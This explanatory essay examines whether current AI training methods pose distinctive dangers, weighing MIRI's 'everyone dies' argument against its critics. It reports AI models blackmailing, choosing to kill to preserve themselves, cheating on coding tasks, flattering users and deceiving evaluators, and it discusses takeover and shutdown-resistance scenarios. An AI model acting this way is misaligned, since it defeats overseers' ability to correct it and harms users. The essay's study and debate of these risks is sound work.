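# Do current ways of building AI pose distinctive dangers, and does the case for danger depend on superintelligence?

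## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that requires thought when people do it, such as translating a contract or proving a theorem. Nearly all of today's leading systems are built with one family of techniques, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large mathematical function until its outputs score well. Some of the leading experts in these techniques warn that they could lead to catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case.

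Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain that matters. Their argument combines a worry about the techniques with a worry about superintelligence. If the techniques are the problem, some of the danger might remain even if no one ever builds a superintelligence. Changing the techniques might not help much, however, if the problem is superintelligence itself.

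### How developers make a current AI system

Most companies keep their methods for building models private. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), it published the training data, logs and code behind six models. The largest has about 379 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the biggest systems. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a short history of the field.

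All of these are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. A neural network is made of stacked layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals from the layer below by numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training changes the weights but not the connections between units.

The weights start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The largest K2 model has 250,624 tokens to choose from. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 1% costs 4.6; a probability of 50% costs only 0.7. Calculus shows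 in which direction a tiny change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the program moves all the weights a small step that way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the weights, $L$ is the loss averaged over a batch of text, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. This is gradient descent, and real training runs use refinements of it. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage, which used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge.

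The usual description of pretraining data as human-made is becoming less accurate. K2's pretraining data include web pages, code and scientific papers, along with about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (software-generated) text. After pretraining, K2 was trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective material, including records of AI systems carrying out tasks.

A model trained only to predict text will continue text, so developers use reinforcement learning to get one that completes tasks. This method makes behaviour more likely when it receives a high score. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model, each for a different kind of work, such as search, tool use or scientific reasoning. Each copy made attempts in an environment such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and the training program adjusted the weights to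 favour what had succeeded. The team then merged the five copies into one model and finally trained it on demonstrations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that scores can also come from human feedback, and that developers keep automatic checking for work with a right answer, such as mathematics or code. Developers also train many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such a model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a browser or a computer, that let it pursue a task over many steps.

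Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make its output resemble existing text, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts them to strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score. This includes reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing what the score's designers wanted to measure.

No one in this process writes the rules by which the finished model will answer a question. Engineers do write ordinary, readable code, but that code adjusts the numbers, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on their book's website. They say that AI is "grown". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects their conclusion but also uses that word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he calls training "more an art than a science". Anyone can download every weight and every training log from the K2 release and still not find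 a statement of why the model prefers one answer to another. Researchers have made some progress in reading the weights, as MIRI's *The Problem* concedes, but MIRI does not think it comes close to what safety would require.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and misalignment

Human-level AI is AI about as capable as a skilled person across most intellectual work. The term is convenient but slightly misleading. MIRI expects weaker systems to combine subhuman and superhuman skills, and stronger ones to fall well outside the human range, so perhaps no system will stay at the human level for long. The *International AI Safety Report* calls present systems "jagged" because their skills are similarly uneven.

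Definitions of superintelligence vary. MIRI uses the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which its owner could run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. A single copy at human speed would be far less alarming. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who proposed a legal ban in September 2026, set the lowest threshold of the three. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so human-level AI would already qualify. A legislator and a MIRI researcher could therefore both say that superintelligence is close and mean events that are years apart.

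Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. The chess program Stockfish pursues victory in the sense that it keeps finding new routes to a win whenever an opponent blocks the old one, and pursuit in this sense doesn't require feelings or desires. MIRI divides the problem into choosing the right goal and getting that goal into the system. It regards the second as the more basic difficulty, because training acts on a system's behaviour and gives developers no direct way to inspect or set what produces that behaviour.

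Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. It could turn human-level AI into superintelligence without further human discovery. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls recursive self-improvement a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s and that lets them skip the technical details.

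### Distinctive compared with what?

Whether the dangers of current methods are distinctive depends on what they are compared with.

An engineer who finds a fault in a conventional program can trace it to particular lines and rewrite them. By contrast, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, points out that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they encode. Developers who dislike something a model does must train it again and test whether the behaviour has gone. But this opacity is not enough to make a system catastrophic. Nobody expects a credit-scoring program to end civilisation, yet Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described the same problem in programs that help to decide on credit cards and bail, where even an expert may not know which pattern in the data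 produced the decision.

The comparison with other ways of building AI is much less settled, partly because the alternatives are hypothetical at this level of ability. MIRI expects that safer ways exist in principle and treats them as a long-term hope. Candidates might include a system with hand-written rules or a working copy of a human brain in software. But an alternative could also be worse. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, surpassed every human player after three days of training without any record of human games. A general system trained that way, from scores alone, would never have learned to imitate people, so it would be a worse choice than today's LLMs for anyone who finds that imitation reassuring.

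Writers also compare AI with other dangerous technologies, usually nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a bomb does not copy itself, improve itself or outthink its owners. Kraus answers that this is only one more analogy, and that one could as easily say nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives while AI descends from comparatively harmless chat assistants. Both points are about what the finished product can do. A superintelligence would have the abilities Yudkowsky and Soares say a bomb lacks however it was built, so we learn little about gradient descent from a difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

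### Two readings of "current methods"

"Current methods" here means training very large neural networks by gradient descent, first on human-made data and then by reinforcement learning. In public argument, people also use the phrase more narrowly, for LLMs trained with more data and computing power, or more broadly, for any large network trained by gradient descent, including those that don't process language.

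Two people can agree on every fact about a superintelligence and how it was built, yet disagree about whether current methods could produce it, because they mean different things by "current methods". Suppose that in 2026 one person says current methods will never produce superintelligence, meaning bigger LLMs, and another says they will, meaning gradient descent on large networks. If a laboratory builds a superintelligence in 2032 by training a large network in simulated physical worlds, with no pretraining on text, both people will have been right.

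Something like this happens in the real debate. Newport writes that "AI is not the same thing as LLMs", and gives as examples the systems that beat people at games and those behind Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins. The narrow reading excludes these systems, while the broad reading groups them with LLMs because they too are neural networks trained by gradient descent. Yudkowsky and Soares use the broad reading. Their thesis, as Kraus quotes it, covers "anything remotely like current techniques", and they say in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* that they did not write their book to warn about LLMs in particular. Their disagreement with Newport is partly verbal, but Newport also doubts that superintelligence is possible.

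Another problem with the narrow reading is that LLMs keep changing. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* traces them from models that followed instructions in 2022, through models trained to reason at length in 2024, to the agents of 2026. People used to object that an LLM thinks only in a single pass, but developers then trained LLMs to produce long chains of reasoning and revise them. A 2023 forecast that LLMs would hit a wall was about a recipe that no leading developer now follows.

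### Three claims of inevitability

When people call superintelligence inevitable, they may mean that it is possible at all, that current methods are enough to build it, or that someone will build it whatever others do. Evidence for any one of these claims gives little support to the others.

The argument that superintelligent machines are possible rests on the premise that nothing in physics requires silicon to remain inferior to brains, which Kraus finds in the Yudkowsky and Soares book. Newport replies that we do not know whether such machines are possible. Whether current methods are enough to build them is a separate question. A safety researcher commenting on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* agreed with him that LLMs are not on the path to superintelligence, but strenuously disagreed that this was a reason not to talk about it. Another reader commented that if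 LLMs cannot scale that far, researchers will look for an approach that can. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that "it isn't clear" whether LLMs can reach superintelligence.

The claim that someone will build powerful AI regardless is about companies and governments. Amodei argued in January 2026 that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if democracies stop, authoritarian states will continue. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for slower gains in capability, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still held that a full stop was both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks governments should pause and try very hard for an international deal before anyone concludes that a full stop is infeasible. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic, but their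 title begins with "if", and they also propose a treaty, which would be pointless if they thought nobody could prevent the outcome.

### The older argument and four present views

The case for danger is older than LLMs. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell us how to control it. As Müller recounts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), including brain emulation, biological enhancement and networks of people and machines. Neither argument depends on gradient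 descent, the method used to train current models. Current methods could make superintelligence harder or easier to control, or they could fail to produce it, and people who have thought about the question for years disagree about which.

Yudkowsky, Soares and those who agree with them hold that current methods give developers no reliable way to choose a superintelligence's goals, and that building one with these methods would therefore kill everyone. Newport and other sceptics hold that these methods will fall short of superintelligence, or that progress will be slow enough for societies to manage. Others hold that AI can cause catastrophe without superintelligence, for instance by helping people make weapons or a small group seize power. Some hold that current methods are safer than the likely alternatives, because a system trained first on human writing takes on human concepts and does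 much of its reasoning in words that people can read.

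## The view that superintelligence built by current methods would kill everyone

MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares now heads, argues in *The Problem* that a superintelligence built with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods" would probably wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that qualification, though the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits it. Because the qualification covers understanding as well as methods, the warning would still apply to a laboratory that switched to a new technique but understood it no better.

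This is a conditional claim. "Anyone who drinks this will die" can be true of a bottle that nobody ever opens, and Yudkowsky and Soares could likewise be right about superintelligence even if nobody builds one. MIRI's research leadership also makes a much stronger prediction. It puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If superintelligence is the only route to extinction that this figure covers, then

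$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{built})$$

and the product can exceed 90% only if both factors do. Someone who accepted the conditional claim completely, but gave superintelligence a one-in-ten chance, would put the danger at 10%.

The argument for the conditional claim has four steps. An AI that can do superhuman work over long periods will pursue goals persistently. Current training methods will not give it the goals its developers intended. It will achieve almost any other goal better by taking resources and control from people. Once it is powerful enough to do that, nobody will be able to correct its goals. Critics have attacked each step.

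### Why a superintelligence would pursue goals

Long, difficult projects keep running into surprises. To finish one, a system needs skill at getting round obstacles and a disposition to keep going, and MIRI thinks that having both is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. People who remarked that ChatGPT did not seem to pursue any goal also said it was bad at large engineering projects, and MIRI thinks the two observations are connected. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 did more long-term planning than earlier models and also acted more tenaciously.

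People can be obstacles too. An AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill has the same reason to get round a person in its path as to get round a wall. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would leave the ball at the bottom.

The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that "goal-directed" is too vague to carry this much weight. The most extreme kind of goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome $s$ a value $U(s)$ and always takes the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

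$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

A system that maximises some outcome has a reason to control anything that affects it, which could mean nearly everything. But no physical system can fully calculate how to maximise an outcome. A thermostat steers towards a temperature without looking for new ways to reach it, and Grace thinks many useful AI systems could be "weak pseudo-agents", closer to the thermostat than to the maximiser. A robot could keep a house tidy by following a huge set of rules for what to do in each situation, and nothing in those rules would lead it to improve itself or take over the neighbourhood. An AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable could plan strategy and forecast sales without considering how to manipulate everybody's brain.

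Grace also doubts that the market will favour maximisers. If a single-minded system causes havoc whenever its goal is slightly wrong, customers will see minor versions of this and buy something less single-minded. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. A system also needs long-term goals before it has a reason to take over the world. For example, a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the game accumulating resources to invest in better chess.

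Some of this is now dated. In 2022 Grace could describe a future in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Developers have since put a lot of effort into building agents. But an agent that works for hours could still be a weak pseudo-agent, so a narrower version of the objection remains.

This objection is weakest against superintelligence. A robot can tidy a house by following familiar routines, but nobody has a routine for preventing every disease. A system that reliably achieved what humanity had not would have to find new methods, and some of the effective ones would involve acquiring resources or misleading people. Grace is still right that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that how much of it would cause a disaster is an empirical question, for which MIRI gives no figure.

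### Why training would produce the wrong goals

AI is "grown, not crafted", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, so no engineer chooses the solution that training finds. In *Why does gradient descent matter?* they describe that solution as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer".

The optimiser works from a score, and the score depends only on behaviour. Imagine two versions of an assistant. One pursues the user's welfare and the other pursues the user's approval. In every training example, the helpful answer happens to be the one that users approve of, so both versions give the same answers. Writing $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ for their answers to an input $x$,

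$$f_A(x) = f_B(x)\ \text{for every training input } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad L(A) = L(B)$$

where $L$ is again the loss. The score gives no reason to prefer one version to the other. They will part ways only when welfare and approval do, and that may first happen after training has ended.

MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns which behaviour leads to which consequences, but it does not come to share your wish to stay alive. Similarly, a model could give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having their values. MIRI expects that penalising a model for reasoning that looks dangerous may only hide such reasoning.

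So far, this shows that training could produce the wrong goal. To show that it probably would, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spreading of genes, including through relatives. Yet it gave people other desires, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, rather than a desire to spread their genes as such. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people became clever enough to invent junk food. MIRI concludes that even a simple and exact target need not produce a mind that pursues it, and that the substitutes the mind pursues can stop serving that target once the mind is intelligent enough to change its surroundings. The substitutes would also be hard to guess in advance, just as nobody could have worked out from natural selection alone that people would prefer their ice cream frozen.

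Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say the analogy with evolution fails in a crucial respect. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds nothing a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. They therefore think gradient descent is more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. Barnett and colleagues say that in cases like this you do get what you train for, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

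Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted the difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an August 2025 page on the book's website, but they think it makes matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and has to produce an entire brain. With so little room, natural selection could not encode a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. A simple way to make a creature seem like a good friend was to make it one. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without making the model a real friend, just as a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

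This reply is ingenious, but the more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less we can learn about AI from junk food. The analogy is still useful as a warning that selecting for behaviour need not instil the goal behind the selection. The lending example is not much better, because the child starts with evolved dispositions, such as caring what other people think, and a network with random weights has none. Experiments on trained models are better evidence than either comparison.

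#### How wrong would the goals have to be?

Grace raises a different doubt about the wrong-goals step. People's values differ, yet few of us would call it a catastrophe if someone else's values shaped the future. An AI's values could presumably also differ somewhat from ours without disaster, so the question is how close to ours training can get them.

Yudkowsky argued in an older essay that human value is fragile. A mind with human values except boredom, for instance, might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace answers that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a network trained on photographs of faces almost never does. People writing down human values from memory could similarly forget boredom, but nobody trains modern AI from such a list.

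The comparison with faces is limited because an image generator can succeed by staying close to its examples, but there are no examples of superhuman work to stay close to. If someone takes a network that scores how face-like a picture is and searches for the picture with the highest score, the result is often not a face. Similarly, a superintelligence searching for the outcome that scores highest on a slightly wrong version of human values could find one that humans would not value.

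Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could be almost anything. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this case most, so their disagreement with Grace depends largely on how often training would produce such a system.

#### Could any evidence count against the claim?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Every day, millions of people use AI models in situations that never appeared in training, and the models rarely if ever plot to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence, because developers trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A co-worker who brings in home-made cookies could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe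 this without specific evidence.

The book's online material does offer evidence from real systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming
- several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic constructed
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks
- the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"
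- ChatGPT flattering its users after an update
- chatbots driving users into delusion, psychosis and suicide

They say these incidents are just what we would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are thoroughly human, and that such incidents are rare.

A little probability helps here. How strongly friendly behaviour supports the view that a model has the intended goals depends on this ratio:

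$$\frac{P(\text{friendly behaviour} \mid \text{intended goals})}{P(\text{friendly behaviour} \mid \text{other goals})}$$

If training produces friendly behaviour whatever the underlying goals are, both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1, and the behaviour teaches us very little about those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about that. The cookie comparison fails here because we know a lot about what motivates other people, and no one has adjusted a colleague's brain billions of times to make them seem kind.

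But the ratio is not close to 1 everywhere. Training has less influence on behaviour in unfamiliar situations, especially where a model would gain from misbehaving and has no reason to think anyone is watching. Consistently good behaviour in those situations would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, just as bad behaviour counts in their favour. So their claim about training can be tested now, even though nobody can safely test their claims about superintelligence.

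Whether the motives are "alien" matters less than either side suggests. One reader of the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, simply because that person would want things other people don't.

### Why most goals leave no room for people

MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill people without hating them, much as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site. People depend on air, water, sunlight and land that it could use for almost any goal. They could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which gives the first a reason to remove them. Even if people posed no threat to it, the waste heat from its rapidly growing industry might make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

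MIRI cannot say which goal a superintelligence would have, but it denies that this ignorance makes a good outcome as likely as a bad one. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't make its chance of winning 50%. MIRI also rejects the argument that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners, which draws on some economists' reasoning suggesting that a stronger party still gains by trading with a weaker one. It replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

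MIRI argues that a superintelligence would be able to get rid of us. As a minimum, MIRI pictures something like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do, which amounts to about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments take time however fast one thinks, but expects such minds to plan around slow tests, as the designers of space probes do.

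Grace thinks this kind of reasoning gives too much credit to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation among huge numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years, and it still needed a large workforce after the mathematician John von Neumann joined. So a single AI somewhat smarter than any person should not be able to outdo a whole civilisation. This is a good objection to stories in which one slightly superhuman system quickly takes over. It is much weaker against MIRI's scenario of a nation of fast-thinking scientists, and Grace allows that many AI systems together could make great progress.

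#### Would a superintelligence not know better?

The usual explanation of how something so intelligent could destroy humanity for the sake of a pointless goal is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Orthogonality* with tiny titanium cubes. A person who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them efficiently, even if they found cubes boring. Another mind could have the same skills and use them just to make as many cubes as possible. It could understand morality better than we do and get full marks in an ethics exam, but its actions would still depend on its calculations about cubes.

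Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses, which would make the argument invalid. The case has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival. Müller and Cannon find the premise about control plausible for general intelligence, the broad human kind, which includes the ability to step back and ask whether one is doing the right thing. They find the premise about goals plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

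Müller and Cannon don't think the argument for danger can be repaired by choosing one meaning of "intelligence". An AI with general intelligence could reconsider its goals, as people do. An AI with purely instrumental intelligence might be like today's chess programs, which play superbly but know nothing about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can think that far beyond the game could not also realise that keeping promises is good, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

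Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. The Go program could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but if "utility" means games won, the statement is false, and greater intelligence would make the program less likely to believe it. Reflection on goals also needs a standard of comparison. Suppose that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still has the paperclip goal, so it will compare the choices by how many paperclips they lead to, and will usually keep its goal.

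An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could change that goal in special circumstances. For example, it would switch to preserving ecosystems if a stronger AI promised it a huge number of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy all its paperclips otherwise. This is all reasoning about means to an end. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, so the argument doesn't need to use "intelligence" in two senses.

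His one exception is that a superintelligence might abandon a terrible goal if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing us with something better. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

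Häggström's reply works well for an AI with one definite final goal, though he admits that assuming such stable goals makes part of his case slightly circular. It is less clear that current methods produce such systems. People have many conflicting goals and revise them, and a network trained on human writing and then on thousands of different tasks might be more like a person in this respect than like the paperclip maker. That would not make it safe, since nobody knows how it would revise its goals. Häggström also discusses an intermediate possibility, in which an AI's goals drift towards one of a limited number of resting points. Developers would then have to make sure that it started near a good one.

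The orthogonality thesis does not imply that a disaster is likely. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis is only that possible AI designs include some that make paperclips and some that are nice. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it doesn't establish which goals are easy to instil. For that they rely on their claims about training, so anyone who rejects those claims can accept orthogonality and still expect things to go well. Häggström, who defends the standard argument, puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, far from MIRI's figure.

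### Why nobody could correct the mistake afterwards

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence because of what they call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, while after it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their safety ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first try after it.

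More testing beforehand may not help. MIRI says you can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by watching them use power in a board game. An AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well until it could win and, once it was strong enough, to resist any attempt to change its goal.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, when it can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they expect developers to learn from what goes wrong. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and fixed them.

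In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier says that the one-try argument depends on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. She says Yudkowsky and Soares barely mention this premise, which gets two sentences in their introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has already spent plenty of time there. She thinks that people will get more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is quick. She still counts herself among those who seriously worry about superintelligence.

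In reply to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. The book's online material explains why with a story about raising dragons. If the dragons are unfriendly, it makes little difference how fast they grow, because they will roast you once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

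Time helps only if the failures along the way are visible, survivable and similar to the ones that would matter later. Flattery meets the first two conditions, since users notice it and live through it, but developers who fix it learn little about a system that conceals its goals. Deception is more relevant. MIRI expects the first AIs that try to deceive their evaluators to do it badly, and worries that observers will therefore decide that AI deception is harmless. Yet clumsy deception is the sort of warning that Barnett and colleagues expect in the middle stage. Whether such a warning leads to safer systems depends on how companies and governments respond, as well as on the technology.

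Yudkowsky is right that slow progress would not guarantee safety, but Collier makes the stronger case about how confident we should be of disaster. Without a sudden leap, people would have many chances to notice and fix a problem, and it is hard to be nearly certain that they would waste all of them.

### How much depends on gradient descent

Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky reached this conclusion before he had the evidence he now gives for it. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would write AI by hand, but he already expected it to end up with alien values because its values would change drastically as it rewrote itself into a superintelligence. Now he and Soares rely on the fact that developers grow AI and cannot put values in directly. Collier asks why they spend so much of the book on current methods if superintelligence is dangerous however people build it.

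In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply partly that LLMs are the approach that currently works, and that studying them shows how little anyone understands about the minds that developers are growing. This explains the choice of example but doesn't fully answer Collier's complaint, because someone who reaches the same conclusion from opposite premises may have found a robust truth or may just be attached to the conclusion.

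Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to gradient descent, which developers happen to use, and to any other automatic search that rewards behaviour and leaves an AI's goals unreadable. They write that a mature AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained". If researchers invented a way to read an AI's goals and set them directly, the main reason for expecting the wrong goals would disappear. A superintelligence could still be deadly if its makers chose its goals badly, but they could at least check what they had chosen before switching it on.

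AI systems that are trained by gradient descent but are not superintelligent could still acquire goals that nobody intended, and could cheat or deceive people in pursuit of them. But people could usually switch off and retrain such a system, and it would not have the power to kill everyone by itself. The argument that everyone would die therefore depends on superintelligence, although the reason for expecting a superintelligence to have the wrong goals comes mostly from the training methods.

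Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether current methods will lead to superintelligence. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, written in July 2025, they say that minor adjustments to current techniques might be enough. It might also be enough for these techniques to produce an AI that can build a slightly smarter one, which could then continue the process. Or the field might need another new idea as important as AlexNet, the 2012 network that transformed image recognition. AI systems still struggled with the video game Pokémon at the time, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that in 2019 AI had struggled to talk coherently.

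Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a "wild guess" about what LLMs lacked in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126 layers, and each performs about four operations in sequence. The model can therefore do only about 500 sequential steps for each token, however many operations it does in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares suspected that such models relied on an enormous stock of fairly shallow patterns. A model that writes out its reasoning can exceed this limit, because each new token can build on the ones before it, and by August 2025 the latest models already seemed less shallow to them.

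Their thesis covers any large network trained in this way, so it does not depend on whether LLMs in particular become superintelligent. If no such network can ever become superintelligent, the warning does not apply to anything.

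## The views that current methods fall short, or that progress will be slow and manageable

Many people reject the case for doom for reasons that don't depend on what a superintelligence would want. Some think that LLMs cannot become superintelligent, and therefore that the warning is about a machine today's leading companies don't know how to build. Others expect AI to become very capable but to change the world slowly and leave people in control.

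Both views are reasons not to panic, but neither depends on the other. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks LLMs are a dead end and is trying to build more capable AI with a different approach. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known statement of the view that progress will be slow and manageable, and their argument does not require LLMs to stop improving. When an LLM helps to prove a famous theorem, anyone who thought LLMs could not reason that well has to reconsider, but we learn almost nothing about how soon hospitals will reorganise around AI.

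### Models of the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. In late 2025 he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. In an April 2026 lecture, reported by Brown University (2026), he said that investors had put hundreds of billions into an industry that was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS".

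LeCun said in July that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" with real signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He gave his reason in Seoul in October, saying that coding and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

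LeCun would rather have a system learn from images, sound and other sensors how the world behaves, including what will happen if the system acts. He calls this a world model. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is an action, the model is a function $f$ that predicts the next state. The system can then plan by comparing sequences of actions before it takes any of them:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} C(s_T)\qquad\text{where}\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

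Here $C$ is a cost that is low when the final state is the one the designers want. A robot clearing a table could predict that pulling off the cloth would break the plates, and lift them off first, even if it had never broken a plate.

Nobody can predict every detail of a video, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), therefore compresses its input into a more abstract state and predicts that instead. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes a robot that used one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, and learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before.

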